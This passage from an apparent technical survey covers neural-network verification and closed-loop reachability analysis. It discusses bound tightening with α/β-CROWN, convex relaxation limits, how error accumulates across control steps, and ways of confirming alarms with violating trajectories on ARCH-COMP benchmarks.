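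Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best slopes and stop at any time. α-CROWN searches by gradient ascent, repeatedly computing how the final bound changes with each slope and adjusting all the slopes a little. *Fast and Complete* (2020) combined this kind of tightening with branch and bound, which systematically splits a problem into parts, and reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time.

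The slopes also affect the intervals $[l, u]$ in the middle of the network, and a program can optimise those intervals together with the final bound. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), this is why α-CROWN can produce tighter bounds than a typical linear-programming verifier. In Yang's example, however, α-CROWN gives no improvement, because the loss comes from the upper line, which is already the lowest line that stays above the bend.

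### Splitting a neuron

The analyser can remove the bend by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The neuron is exactly linear in each case. In Yang's example, if $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, then $y_2 - y_1 = 2x_2 + 2.5$, which is at least 0.5. If $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, then $y_1 = 0$ and the difference is $x_1 + x_2 + 2.5$, which is also at least 0.5. The property therefore holds in both cases, and the exact minimum is 0.5.

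Usually the analyser must also use the condition that defines each case, which ordinary bound propagation cannot do. For example, take a lower bound on $x$ in the case $x \ge 0$ of the interval [−1, 1]. The interval alone gives −1. β-CROWN subtracts a multiple $\beta x$, with $\beta \ge 0$, from the expression it is minimising. Because $x$ is not negative in this case, the subtraction cannot raise the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With $\beta = 1$ the expression becomes $x - x = 0$, and the bound is exact. A program can optimise these multipliers together with the slopes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the practical advantage that a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases in parallel without solving a linear program for each.

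The obstacle is the number of cases, which can reach $2^k$ for $k$ unstable neurons. That is 128 for seven neurons and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Branch and bound splits only the cases it cannot yet prove, so it often finishes after far fewer, but it is not guaranteed to finish in reasonable time.

Yang and colleagues tighten the intervals without splitting. They assume that the property fails and use linear programming to find which inputs would still be possible. In their example, this narrows the unstable neuron's input from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1]. The new upper line raises the bound on $y_2 - y_1$ from −0.5 to 0.25, which is enough to prove the property.

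### The convex relaxation barrier

The tightest convex region around one unstable ReLU neuron is a triangle, bounded by the upper line and both extreme lower lines, $0$ and $x$. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that choosing better lines cannot give tighter bounds than using this triangle at every unstable neuron. This limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and the zonotope methods. The paper's experiments computed the triangle bounds for image classifiers and took more than 22 CPU-years.

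The best possible relaxation of this kind was only slightly better than an existing fast method. Attacks that searched for a misclassified image needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the verifier could certify as harmless. Part of this gap could exist because the attacks missed smaller changes that also cause misclassification. But Salman and colleagues also compared error rates with an exact solver's results where they had them, and the optimal relaxation did little to close that gap either.

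The barrier applies to methods that relax each activation separately as a function of its summed input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame it by relaxing a neuron as a function of all its individual inputs, which gives a smaller region than the triangle. Other methods relax several neurons jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that these methods also have a limit, even if they use the tightest possible convex region for every layer.

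Convex relaxations of a network can be loose for the same reason as convex enclosures of a parabola. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a shape with two arms, which end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex region around this shape contains the midpoint of those ends, (1, 1), which the layer never outputs. The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the layer's outputs. This is 0 at the midpoint but at least 1 on the true shape, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0, while the true minimum is 1. Mao and colleagues show that such errors can be arbitrarily large.

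Dividing the input set into suitable convex pieces provably makes the bounds exact, and multi-neuron relaxations provably need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones. Verifiers now combine splitting with relaxation. α,β-CROWN starts with optimised linear bounds and splits neurons only if those fail. An extension called BICCOS uses the cases already examined to derive further constraints, which tighten the bounds on the remaining cases.

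### Back round the loop

In a closed loop, the network's input set depends on earlier bounds, whereas it is fixed for a network in isolation. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan et al., 2019) describes the usual procedure, which encloses the network's commands over the current state set, moves the plant forward under all of those commands, and uses the resulting set as the network's input at the next step. If the range of commands is too wide, the resulting state set is also too wide, and the network's bounds over that set are even looser.

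Suppose the input to a ReLU neuron is centred on 0.3. If it varies by at most 0.3 either way, the neuron is stable and adds no error. If it varies by 0.4, the interval is [−0.1, 0.7] and the gap is 0.0875. If it varies by 0.6, the interval is [−0.3, 0.9] and the gap is 0.225. Widening the interval by 50% makes the gap about 2.6 times as large, and other neurons may also become unstable.

When the set of states widens, the bounds loosen even for states that were already in it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) bounds a network's command between two linear functions of the state, which are valid only over the set for which the analyser computed them. A wider set requires new functions, which generally lie further from the network's true output everywhere. An analyser that passes on only the range of commands also loses the link between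 each state and its own command, which is a separate source of error.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, give an example in which the growth is abrupt. The plant has two state variables,

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 - x_1^3, \qquad \dot x_2 = a,$$

where $a$ is the network's command, and both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9. They analysed four control steps with Polar, a tool that encloses the network's output in a Taylor model, and compared the result with 1,000 simulated samples. The remainder intervals grew as follows:

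| | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ±0.98 | ±4.47 |
| Plant | ±0.17 | ±0.46 |

In one step, the network's remainder became more than four and a half times as wide, while the plant's became less than three times as wide. Tian and colleagues conclude that the network was the main source of the excess. They do not state which network they used here, but their benchmark results for the same plant and starting set suggest that network size matters. Polar verified networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons but failed to finish with three layers of 100. In a plotted run on this benchmark, Polar's enclosure overlapped the unsafe region although the simulated trajectories behaved correctly, so the alarm is probably false.

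The Tora benchmark, a cart stabilised by a rotating actuator, is a more extreme case. When the tool Verisig 2.0 aborted its analysis of a tanh network, its bound on the network's command had reached $10^7$, while the spread of the simulated states had grown roughly linearly.

Relaxing the plant can add more error than loose network bounds do. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues analysed a unicycle model with a controller of 500 ReLU neurons. In the first pass, only seven neurons were unstable, meaning that their inputs could be either positive or negative. There were so few because the starting box was small, 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 in heading and speed. Most of the error that affected the bounds came from the relaxation of the plant. CLIPPER can split either neurons or state sets, depending on which it estimates will tighten the bound more, and it never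 split a neuron on any of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks.

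## How error builds up from step to step

Almost all closed-loop analyses compute each enclosure from the previous one, as *ReachLipBnB* (2022) notes. Any excess in one enclosure therefore carries over to the next, and every step adds more.

### The lost link between state and command

In a system with one state variable, $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$, a controller that always commands $u = -0.5x$ halves the state at every step, so a start anywhere in [−1, 1] leads to [−0.5, 0.5]. If the analyser bounds the controller first and passes only the range of commands, [−0.5, 0.5], to the plant, adding the state and command intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times as wide as the true range. To reach 1.5, the system would need $x = 1$ and $u = 0.5$, but at $x = 1$ the controller commands −0.5.

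If the analyser continues this way, its interval grows by 50% at every step, while the true interval shrinks by 50%. After ten steps the true set is about [−0.001, 0.001] and the enclosure is [−57.7, 57.7]. The bounds on the controller are exact, and a one-dimensional set cannot rotate, so all of this excess comes from treating the state and the command as independent.

According to Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, this approach essentially treats the controller as an adversary. Any state in the set may receive the worst command that the controller gives anywhere in the set. Their example is

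$$\dot x_1 = -2x_1 + x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - 2x_2 + u, \qquad u = -3x_1 - 3x_2.$$

The plant returns to the origin even without control, and the controller speeds this up. The goal of the analysis is to find a box around the origin, with half-widths $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, that no trajectory can leave. At the point $(0, \xi_2)$ on the top edge, the plant alone pushes the state inwards at a rate of $2\xi_2$. At the opposite point, $(0, -\xi_2)$, the controller commands $+3\xi_2$. An analyser that has lost the link between the state and the command must allow this command at the top edge too, where it exceeds the plant's inward push and drives the state out of the box. This happens for every box, so the analysis cannot find one that traps the state.

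With the link intact, any box with $\xi_1/\xi_2$ between 0.5 and 2.5 works. Jafarpour and colleagues also describe a compromise that needs less computation, in which the controller is bounded separately on each edge of the box. On the top edge, $x_2$ has a fixed value, so the analyser can compute the part of the command that depends on $x_2$ exactly. This method certifies ratios from 0.5 to 1.25.

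An analyser can also keep most of the link between state and command by bounding the command between two linear functions of the state. If these bounds place $u$ within 0.05 of $-0.5x$, the next state in the one-variable example lies within 0.05 of $0.5x$. The enclosure is then [−0.55, 0.55] instead of [−1.5, 1.5].

### A recursion for the excess

Let $e(t)$ be the excess width, meaning the enclosure's width minus the true set's width at step $t$. In a simple model, each step multiplies the existing excess by a factor $L$ and adds new excess $d$:

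$$e(t+1) = L\,e(t) + d.$$

If the analysis starts from the exact initial set, then $e(0) = 0$ and

$$e(t) = d\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \ne 1), \qquad e(t) = d\,t \quad (L = 1).$$

With $d = 0.01$, the outcome depends heavily on $L$:

| $L$ | Excess after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 |

The excess levels off at $d/(1-L)$ when $L$ is below 1, as in the first row, where this limit is 0.1, and grows exponentially when $L$ is above 1. $L$ depends on the analysis as well as the system. In the halving example, the analyser that loses the link has $L = 1.5$, even though the true set halves at each step. Its $d$ at each step equals the current width of the true set. For loops in which the network acts continuously, Harapanahalli and colleagues prove bounds on the accuracy of their enclosures using contraction theory, which studies how fast neighbouring trajectories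 approach each other or separate.

When $L$ exceeds 1, early errors contribute the most to the final error. At $L = 1.1$, the 0.01 added in the first step has grown to 1.07 by step 50, and the first ten steps account for 7.2 of the final 11.6. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) therefore uses extra computing time to keep the sets tight at the beginning of a run.

Assuming a constant $d$ is optimistic, because wider sets usually produce larger new errors, such as wider gaps at unstable ReLU neurons. If $d = 0.01 + 0.05\,e$, the effect is the same as raising $L$ from 1.1 to 1.15, and the excess after 50 steps rises from 11.6 to 72.

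For smooth functions, the error bound grows with the square of the width. With $d = 0.01 + 0.05\,e^2$, the excess after 15 steps is 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a constant $d$. It passes 12 at step 34 and 100,000 at step 39, where a constant $d$ would give 4.0. An enclosure can therefore seem usable for most of a run and then become useless within five steps.

### Concrete and symbolic propagation

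Write $f$ for one trip round the loop, including both the network and the plant. Concrete propagation encloses a single trip and then starts again from the result:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \mathrm{box}\big(f(\hat R_t)\big),$$

where "box" stands for any computed box that contains the set. Symbolic propagation composes $k$ trips into one function, $f^k$, and bounds the state after $k$ steps directly in terms of the state at the start:

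$$\underline F(x_t) \le x_{t+k} \le \overline F(x_t) \quad \text{for all } x_t \in \hat R_t,$$

where $\underline F$ and $\overline F$ are linear. Rober and How define the two methods this way, with linear bounds in both. With disturbances, the functions also depend on the disturbance at each step.

After a concrete step, the analyser keeps only a box, given by the smallest and largest value of each state variable. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) explains that this discards correlations between coordinates and across time. For a braking car, for example, the box doesn't show which speeds go with which distances, or which earlier state led to which later one. Symbolic propagation keeps these correlations in the linear functions, except for what the relaxations lose.

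The turning square from the section on wrapping shows how concrete and symbolic propagation differ. Concrete propagation boxes the square after each 45-degree turn, and after eight turns the box is 16 times too wide. Symbolic propagation first multiplies the eight rotation matrices, whose product is the identity, so it returns the original square. For linear systems, this is the difference between $|A|^t$ and $|A^t|$ discussed in that section.

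Concrete propagation can keep the link between state and command within each step if the tool bounds the whole of $f$ at once. The tool then discards correlations only when it draws the box. Concrete error can also affect symbolic propagation, because a tool needs a range for a neuron's input before it can draw lines around that neuron. CLIPPER gets these ranges from a preliminary concrete run. If the concrete boxes are wide by step 10, the lines are loose, which loosens the symbolic bounds.

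Computing time limits the number of steps that a tool can combine. In *OVERT* (2021), which encodes the loop as a set of constraints for an optimiser, each extra step adds about the same number of constraints, and the optimiser's running time can grow exponentially with the total. *OVERT* therefore computes symbolic sets only at some steps, with quicker concrete sets in between. A schedule of 5, 10 and 5 steps, for instance, computes symbolic sets at steps 5, 15 and 20 and restarts from each one. The tool can also skip the final box and have the optimiser check directly whether an unsafe state is reachable, which leads to fewer spurious counterexamples.

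Sidrane and Tumova's algorithm chooses the schedule automatically. It computes symbolic sets from the initial set over one step, then two, then three, until it estimates that a longer calculation would exceed the time budget. It then covers the remaining steps in symbolic jumps of the longest length it reached. On pendulum, cart and car benchmarks, it matched the error of hand-tuned schedules in 20% to 70% less time. Sidrane and Tumova measured error as the total volume of the computed boxes divided by the total volume of boxes around a million simulated states. Samples can miss the extremes, so this ratio somewhat overstates how much larger the boxes are than necessary. The ratio also doesn't count the empty corners inside even the tightest box as error. Other tools use symbolic steps only where an alarm occurs, as a later section explains.

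### Errors from the plant's equations

Many plants follow differential equations, and the analyser has to enclose their solution between one command and the next. A common approach is to use a Taylor polynomial in time and add a bound on the remainder. In the simplest version, with time step $h$,

$$x(t+h) = x(t) + h\,\dot x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2\,\ddot x(s)$$

for some time $s$ during the step. If $\ddot x$ never exceeds $M$ in size, the remainder is at most $Mh^2/2$. A run of length $T$ has $T/h$ steps, so with $L = 1$ the remainders add up to at most $MTh/2$. For $M = 1$, ten seconds and steps of 0.05 seconds, that is 0.25. Halving the step halves this total, and polynomials of higher order reduce it much faster. But $M$ has to cover every state that the set might pass through during the step, so a wide enclosure produces a larger remainder.

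Part of this error accumulates even in linear systems. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) separates the effect of the initial state from the effect of the inputs. The effect of the inputs accumulates over time along with its error, so the method sets a maximum allowed error for each step.

Tools that model the plant in discrete time have no such remainder, because the step formula is the model, but they may still have to linearise the formula. In an aircraft taxiing model that Cai and colleagues analysed, the sideways position changes by $v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta$ at each update, where $\theta$ is the heading error. Replacing the sine with its tangent line at $\theta^*$ leaves a remainder of at most $\tfrac12 v\,\Delta t\,(\theta - \theta^*)^2$. Doubling the spread of headings around $\theta^*$ quadruples this bound, as with the quadratic $d$ in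 the recursion.

### Controllers that choose among discrete actions

Some controllers select one action from a short list. For example, ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, issues turn advisories to steer away from an intruder. Its policy is stored in a large lookup table, which researchers proposed compressing into neural networks. Such a network scores every advisory, and the aircraft follows the one with the best score. If the score ranges of two advisories overlap over the current enclosure, the analyser cannot determine which one the network will select, so it has to follow both.

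*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, which also analyses an ACAS Xu controller, defines a reachable state as the plant's state together with the current command. An analyser can then store a separate set of plant states for each command. But if two advisories are plausible at each of 20 decisions, there can be $2^{20}$ branches, more than a million.

Merging the branches saves work but can cause a false alarm. Rober and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. One convex set around both routes also covers the obstacle. Loose bounds on the scores can also make an advisory appear possible when no state in the true set would trigger it. The analyser then follows that branch too, and may report a collision that cannot happen.

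Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided this ambiguity by rounding the network's inputs to a grid. Each rounded input has a single advisory, which the analyser can find by running the network. They then worked backwards from unsafe states. They assumed perfect sensors, instant responses to advisories and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system, but still concluded that the network was unsafe. However, this verdict applies to the controller with rounded inputs, which can behave differently from the original.

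### One-step and multi-step error on a taxiing aircraft

Cai and colleagues measured how much of the excess arises within a step and how much between steps. Their aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, and once a second a controller uses a camera image to steer it towards the centre of the runway. A neural network generates the images, as in their braking benchmark. The state is the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and a grid divides the possible states into 128 × 128 cells.

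Their baseline is a method that Katz and colleagues published in 2022. It bounds the steering command over one cell and combines this range with the cell's positions and headings to get a box of successor states. It then marks every cell that the box touches and continues from those whole cells. This introduces two errors:

- **One-step error** is the excess within a control period. The baseline pairs the largest heading error with the largest steering command, although the controller steers against the heading error.
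- **Multi-step error** comes from rounding the result outward to whole cells before the next step.

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues analysed the network and the aircraft's motion together, which they call composition. They first added the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer and ran α,β-CROWN. This failed because the initial bounds allowed steering angles beyond 90 degrees, and the equations contain a tangent, which is infinite at 90 degrees. They then switched to an exact analysis of the ReLU network that records which command belongs to which state, and they linearised the motion. To reduce multi-step error, they used a method they call unrolling, which chains two control periods into one larger network and rounds only after the second.

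| Reachable cells | Baseline | 1-step (composition) | 2-step (composition and unrolling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 2, starting from one cell | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| At convergence | 661 | 383 | 240 |

At step 2, composition and unrolling each remove 15 cells. At convergence, composition removes 278 and unrolling another 143. The two errors interact, so these shares could differ if unrolling were applied first. The 240 cells that remain are also an over-approximation, and nobody knows how many of them the aircraft can reach.

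The convergence results come from a much larger starting set, with positions up to 10 metres from the centre line and headings up to 10 degrees off. All three enclosures shrink for 22 to 26 seconds and then stop changing. The controller keeps steering the aircraft back toward the centre line, which is the $L < 1$ case of the recursion, so the excess settles at a fixed level. The baseline's level is 175% above the 2-step method's. But the 2-step method took about 3,955 machine-hours to analyse all the cells, compared with about 51 for the 1-step method.

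The extra width causes false alarms when conditions are less favourable. Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells and started the aircraft within 9 metres of the centre line. The baseline and the 1-step method both failed at three seconds to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. The 2-step method succeeded, so both alarms were false. With a less thoroughly trained controller and the original grid, only the baseline raised a false alarm, at 15 seconds.

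### The braking benchmark and a car that has almost stopped

The emergency braking benchmark uses a grid of 100 × 100 cells covering distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. The image generator is a conditional GAN, a network trained to produce realistic images that match a given condition, here the distance. It produces greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the four numbers that vary them each lie between −0.01 and 0.01. One part of the controller estimates the distance from the image, and another turns the estimate and the true speed into a braking command. The colour-image version uses a larger network with attention layers.

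The car's equations are linear, so Cai and colleagues could add them to the network as a final layer and have α,β-CROWN bound the next distance and speed directly. They then rounded these bounds outward to whole cells, as in the taxiing study. When they rounded after every step, they could not prove any cell safe.

The failure is clearest in the cell furthest from the obstacle (59.4 to 60 metres) with the lowest speeds (0 to 0.3 m/s). Even with the brakes off, a car loses $0.05 \times 2.53 = 0.127$ m/s per step. Cai and colleagues give the deceleration as $0.009u + 0.0042$, which would be far too weak in m/s². If these coefficients are fractions of 30 m/s lost per step, they agree with the constants from Akinwande and colleagues, since $0.0042 \times 30 = 0.126$.

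The fastest car in the cell therefore stops within three steps:

| Step | Lowest distance (m) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.400 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 59.385 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 59.376 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 59.374 | stopped |

It travels 2.6 centimetres in total. But after the first step, the set extends 1.5 centimetres past the cell's edge at 59.4 metres. The 1-step method then marks the whole neighbouring cell as reachable, which adds distances down to 58.8 metres and brings back speeds up to 0.3 m/s. After the next step, the set extends 1.5 centimetres past the edge at 58.8 metres, and the method again marks the whole neighbouring cell as reachable.

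The enclosure moves 0.6 metres closer to the obstacle at every step. At 20 steps per second, that is 12 m/s, forty times the speed of the fastest car in the starting cell. After 99 steps, or just under five seconds, the enclosure fills the cell next to the obstacle. That cell includes states where the car has reached the obstacle and is still moving, so the analysis flags the starting cell, although every car that starts there stops more than 59 metres from the obstacle.

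The error keeps building up because the rounding restores speed that the car has lost. To leave the lowest row of cells in a single step, the fastest car in that row would have to lose 0.3 m/s, which takes a braking command of at least 0.64. After any weaker command, the rounding restores all the lost speed. Faster cars have the same problem, because every row is 0.3 m/s high.

The table also shows that this alarm depends on rounding the boxes to the grid. An analyser that carried the boxes forward without rounding would prove this cell safe in three steps. The grid lets the tool analyse each cell once and reuse the result for every trajectory that enters it, but the tool must then round every set to whole cells.

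Cai and colleagues proved this cell safe by leaving two steps between roundings. The equations suggest why. Over two steps, the fastest car stops if its two braking commands add up to at least 0.17, whereas over one step it needs a command of at least 0.64. Over three steps, it stops without braking. Unrolling more steps let them certify more of the grid, but beyond three steps the combined network became too large to analyse in practice. Lowering the control frequency also reduces the number of roundings, although it makes the car's braking slightly worse.

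## Confirming an alarm with a real violating trajectory

The false alarm about the nearly stopped cars came with an apparent route to a crash, a chain of neighbouring cells leading to the obstacle. Some car crosses from each cell in the chain to the next, but no car makes more than one of these moves.

To confirm an alarm, an engineer needs one unbroken trajectory of the analysed model that starts at some $x_0 \in R_0$, has an allowed disturbance at each step, and reaches a state $x_k \in U$.

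A point where the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set is only a candidate for the state $x_k$, since there may be no trajectory from an allowed initial state that reaches it. If the specification requires the system to reach a goal, a violating trajectory is one that does not reach the goal within the allowed time.

In the braking benchmark, a violation that takes all 238 steps is specified by 954 numbers, two for the start and four image numbers for each step. Finding such a list is harder than checking it, which takes a single simulation.

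### From the enclosure back to a start state

Some enclosures can suggest which initial states to try. A zonotope describes each state by the multipliers on its generator vectors. If the analyser carries the initial set's multipliers through every step, the values that describe an initial state also identify a small region that contains the later state reached from it. Boxes don't help with this, because nothing links a point in a later box to a point in the first one.

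*Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) compares set shapes by whether they preserve this link. Zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models can preserve it through all the operations considered. Star sets, which are like zonotopes but put linear constraints on the multipliers, lose it when the system squares or multiplies variables.

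Their example is an oscillator without a controller. It starts at $(-1 + 0.2\alpha_1,\; 1 + 0.2\alpha_2)$, with both multipliers between −1 and 1, and must satisfy $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 6.4$ after one second. With their published coefficients, the polynomial zonotope gives

$$x_1 + 2x_2 \in 5.77 + 0.05\,\alpha_1 + 0.66\,\alpha_2 - 0.22\,\alpha_1^2 - 0.2\,\alpha_1\alpha_2 + [-0.59,\, 0.59],$$

where the last interval collects the errors of the analysis. At the centre of the starting square both multipliers are zero, so the result is at most 6.36 and that start is provably safe. The polynomial peaks at 6.46, for a start near (−1.07, 1.2). This start is the best candidate, but the error interval allows any result from 5.87 to 7.05, so the formula cannot confirm a violation. Kochdumper and colleagues obtained a violating trajectory by this optimisation in 0.12 seconds.

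On a drone model with 12 variables, the same method took 0.13 seconds, while a random search by simulated annealing took 10.4 seconds on average. The 0.13 seconds cover only the optimisation and not the time to compute the enclosure, which already existed. Neither example had disturbances. In a system that has them, the method suggests a start state, but the engineer must still find a suitable disturbance sequence.

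A candidate input can also turn out to be safe. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) analyse a small ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs. Their zonotope allows the first output to reach 2 and the second to fall to −0.5. If a first output of 1.5 or more is unsafe, the multipliers of the zonotope's extreme point give the input (0.71, −0.71), for which the network's first output is indeed 2. If instead a second output below −0.25 is unsafe, the multipliers give (−0.71, −0.71), but the second output there is 0, since ReLU never returns a negative number. Koller and colleagues therefore run every candidate through the network before they accept it.

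An exact analysis has no such failures. According to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), the tool NNV can use star sets to construct the complete set of inputs for which a network violates a property. This works for a network in isolation.

### Validated simulation

Numerical error in an ordinary simulation of a differential equation can create a false violation. Take the frictionless oscillator from the section on wrapping, started at (1, 0). Its true path is a circle of radius 1. The simplest solver, forward Euler, follows the tangent for a time $h$ and then recomputes the direction. Each step multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h = 0.05$, one turn takes about 126 steps and ends at $x = 1.17$. If the specification forbids $x \ge 1.1$, the simulation shows a violation even though the true path never goes beyond $x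 = 1$. Better solvers make much smaller errors, but they usually only estimate the error, so a run that barely crosses a limit doesn't prove that the true trajectory crosses it.

Validated simulation removes this doubt by applying reachability analysis to a single start. To prove a violation, the enclosure must lie entirely inside the unsafe set:

$$\hat R_k \subseteq U \quad \text{for some } k.$$

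If $\hat R_k$ lies entirely inside $U$, the true trajectory must be in $U$ too, because it is somewhere in $\hat R_k$. If $\hat R_k$ is only partly inside $U$, the trajectory could be inside or outside $U$.

Enclosing the trajectory from a single initial point is much easier than enclosing all trajectories from a large initial set. The enclosure starts with zero width, so few ReLU neurons are unstable and the remainders in the plant's equations stay small. The method can still fail in a very sensitive system, as it did in Lohner's run from a single point near an unstable equilibrium.

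Sasaki and colleagues describe how tools in the 2026 competition search for violations. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because simulations are not sound. If none does, CORA tries to verify the whole initial set. JuliaReach picks an initial state and computes a validated trajectory from it. CROWN-Reach has a sampling-based falsifier, but Sasaki and colleagues do not mention a set-based check of the runs it finds.

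### Violations in the 2026 competition

All three tools falsified the airplane benchmark. The airplane must keep its sideways position and its three orientation angles between −1 and 1 for two seconds. The three velocity components and the three angles each start between 0 and 1, so the angles can start at their upper limit. JuliaReach's violating trajectory starts with all six equal to 1, and the sideways position is the variable that leaves its range.

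Of the double pendulum's two controllers, called "less robust" and "more robust", the more robust one fails. The names don't indicate which one fails because the two have different specifications. All four state variables start between 1 and 1.3. The less robust controller must keep them between −1.7 and 2 for one second, while the more robust one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. From the corner (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3), JuliaReach found a violation within eighteen control periods of 0.02 seconds. CROWN-Reach found one from the same corner, and CORA confirmed a violation in one of its own simulated runs.

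JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to show this violation. Its proof for the less robust controller took 825 seconds and required splitting the initial set into 72 boxes, since a proof has to cover every trajectory and a violation requires only one. Trying the corners of the initial set first takes little computation, but the worst starting point may lie elsewhere. For the oscillator, the best candidate was on an edge of the starting square.

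VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, shows why the disturbances, here the pilot's choices of acceleration, are part of the evidence. Once a second, a network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a short list. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved safety if the pilot always takes the middle acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation if the pilot always takes the one that leads closest to the other aircraft. The original benchmark allows both choices, so the violation can also occur when the pilot chooses freely, but the proof covers only a pilot who always takes the middle acceleration.

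### Inner approximations

An inner approximation can also prove a violation without identifying a specific trajectory. It is a set $I_k \subseteq R_k$ that contains only states the system can reach, so if it overlaps the unsafe set, a real violation exists.

Goubault and Putot, in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, compute such sets from bounds on slopes. Take a smooth function $f$ on an interval with centre $c$ and half-width $r$, and suppose the size of its slope always lies between $m$ and $M$. Then

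$$[f(c) - mr,\; f(c) + mr] \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{range}(f) \;\subseteq\; [f(c) - Mr,\; f(c) + Mr].$$

The outer range holds because $f$ cannot change faster than $M$. For the inner range, if $m > 0$ then $f$ either rises throughout the interval or falls throughout it. Its value is therefore at least $mr$ above the centre value at one endpoint and at least $mr$ below it at the other, and $f$ takes every value in between because it is continuous.

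Their example is $f(x) = x^2 - x$ on [2, 3]. The value at the centre is 3.75 and the slope runs from 3 to 5, so the inner range is [2.25, 5.25] and the outer range is [1.25, 6.25]. The true range is [2, 6]. The outcome depends on which values are forbidden:

| Forbidden values | Outer range | Inner range | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | overlaps | overlaps | violation |
| 5.5 or more | overlaps | misses | violation |
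| 6.1 or more | overlaps | misses | false alarm |

The inner range proves the violation in the top row. The analyser's results are identical in the other two rows, although only one of those two alarms is false. A simulation from $x = 3$, which gives 6, would confirm the violation in the middle row.

In higher dimensions, inner ranges for separate coordinates do not combine into an inner box. If two coordinates both equal the same number $x$ between 0 and 1, each covers [0, 1], but the system never reaches the point (0, 1). Goubault and Putot get a valid box by assigning each input variable to one output coordinate. Each coordinate must reach its whole range using only its own inputs, whatever values the other inputs take. In one of their examples, this requirement shrinks the inner range of both coordinates from ±0.68 to ±0.64, inside an outer range of ±0.96. For a limit on a single coordinate,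 such as a maximum altitude, that coordinate's inner range is enough.

*RINO*, by Goubault and Putot, extends the method to systems with neural network controllers and uses it to falsify some safety properties. The method needs slopes, so it handles tanh and sigmoid networks but not ReLU. In ten reported benchmark runs, RINO found an inner range for every variable in only one, and for none of the variables in four. The method has to bound the slopes over an outer enclosure, and if these bounds include zero, $m = 0$ and the inner range shrinks to a point or disappears. Loose enclosures therefore cause false alarms and also make real violations harder to prove this way.

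Richer shapes can also help here. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) computes inner approximations as zonotopes. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) works backwards, searching for boxes of initial states that are certain to end in a chosen target. One of its methods samples initial states, keeps those whose forward enclosure lies inside the target, and fits a box to them. The box must then pass a separate forward analysis. If the target is the unsafe set, every initial state in a certified box would lead to a real violation. The box can fail certification if the true set of initial states is curved or has a hole.

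### Verdicts that change with the model

A violating trajectory confirms an alarm only for the model that produced it. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues followed the ARCH-COMP organisers' guidelines and replaced the plants' continuous motion with forward Euler steps. They then sampled trajectories and found four instances that violate their specifications. One is the airplane, which also fails in continuous time. The other three are the single pendulum and the two Tora instances with a goal, all of which CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified in continuous time.

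The Tora equations show how much the time step matters. The cart's position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ follow

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 0.1 \sin x_3,$$

where $x_3$ is the actuator's angle, the only way the controller can influence the cart. Let $r$ be the distance of $(x_1, x_2)$ from the origin. In continuous time, $r$ changes by at most 0.1 per second. A forward Euler step of 0.5 seconds instead gives

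$$r_{k+1} \ge \sqrt{1.25}\; r_k - 0.05.$$

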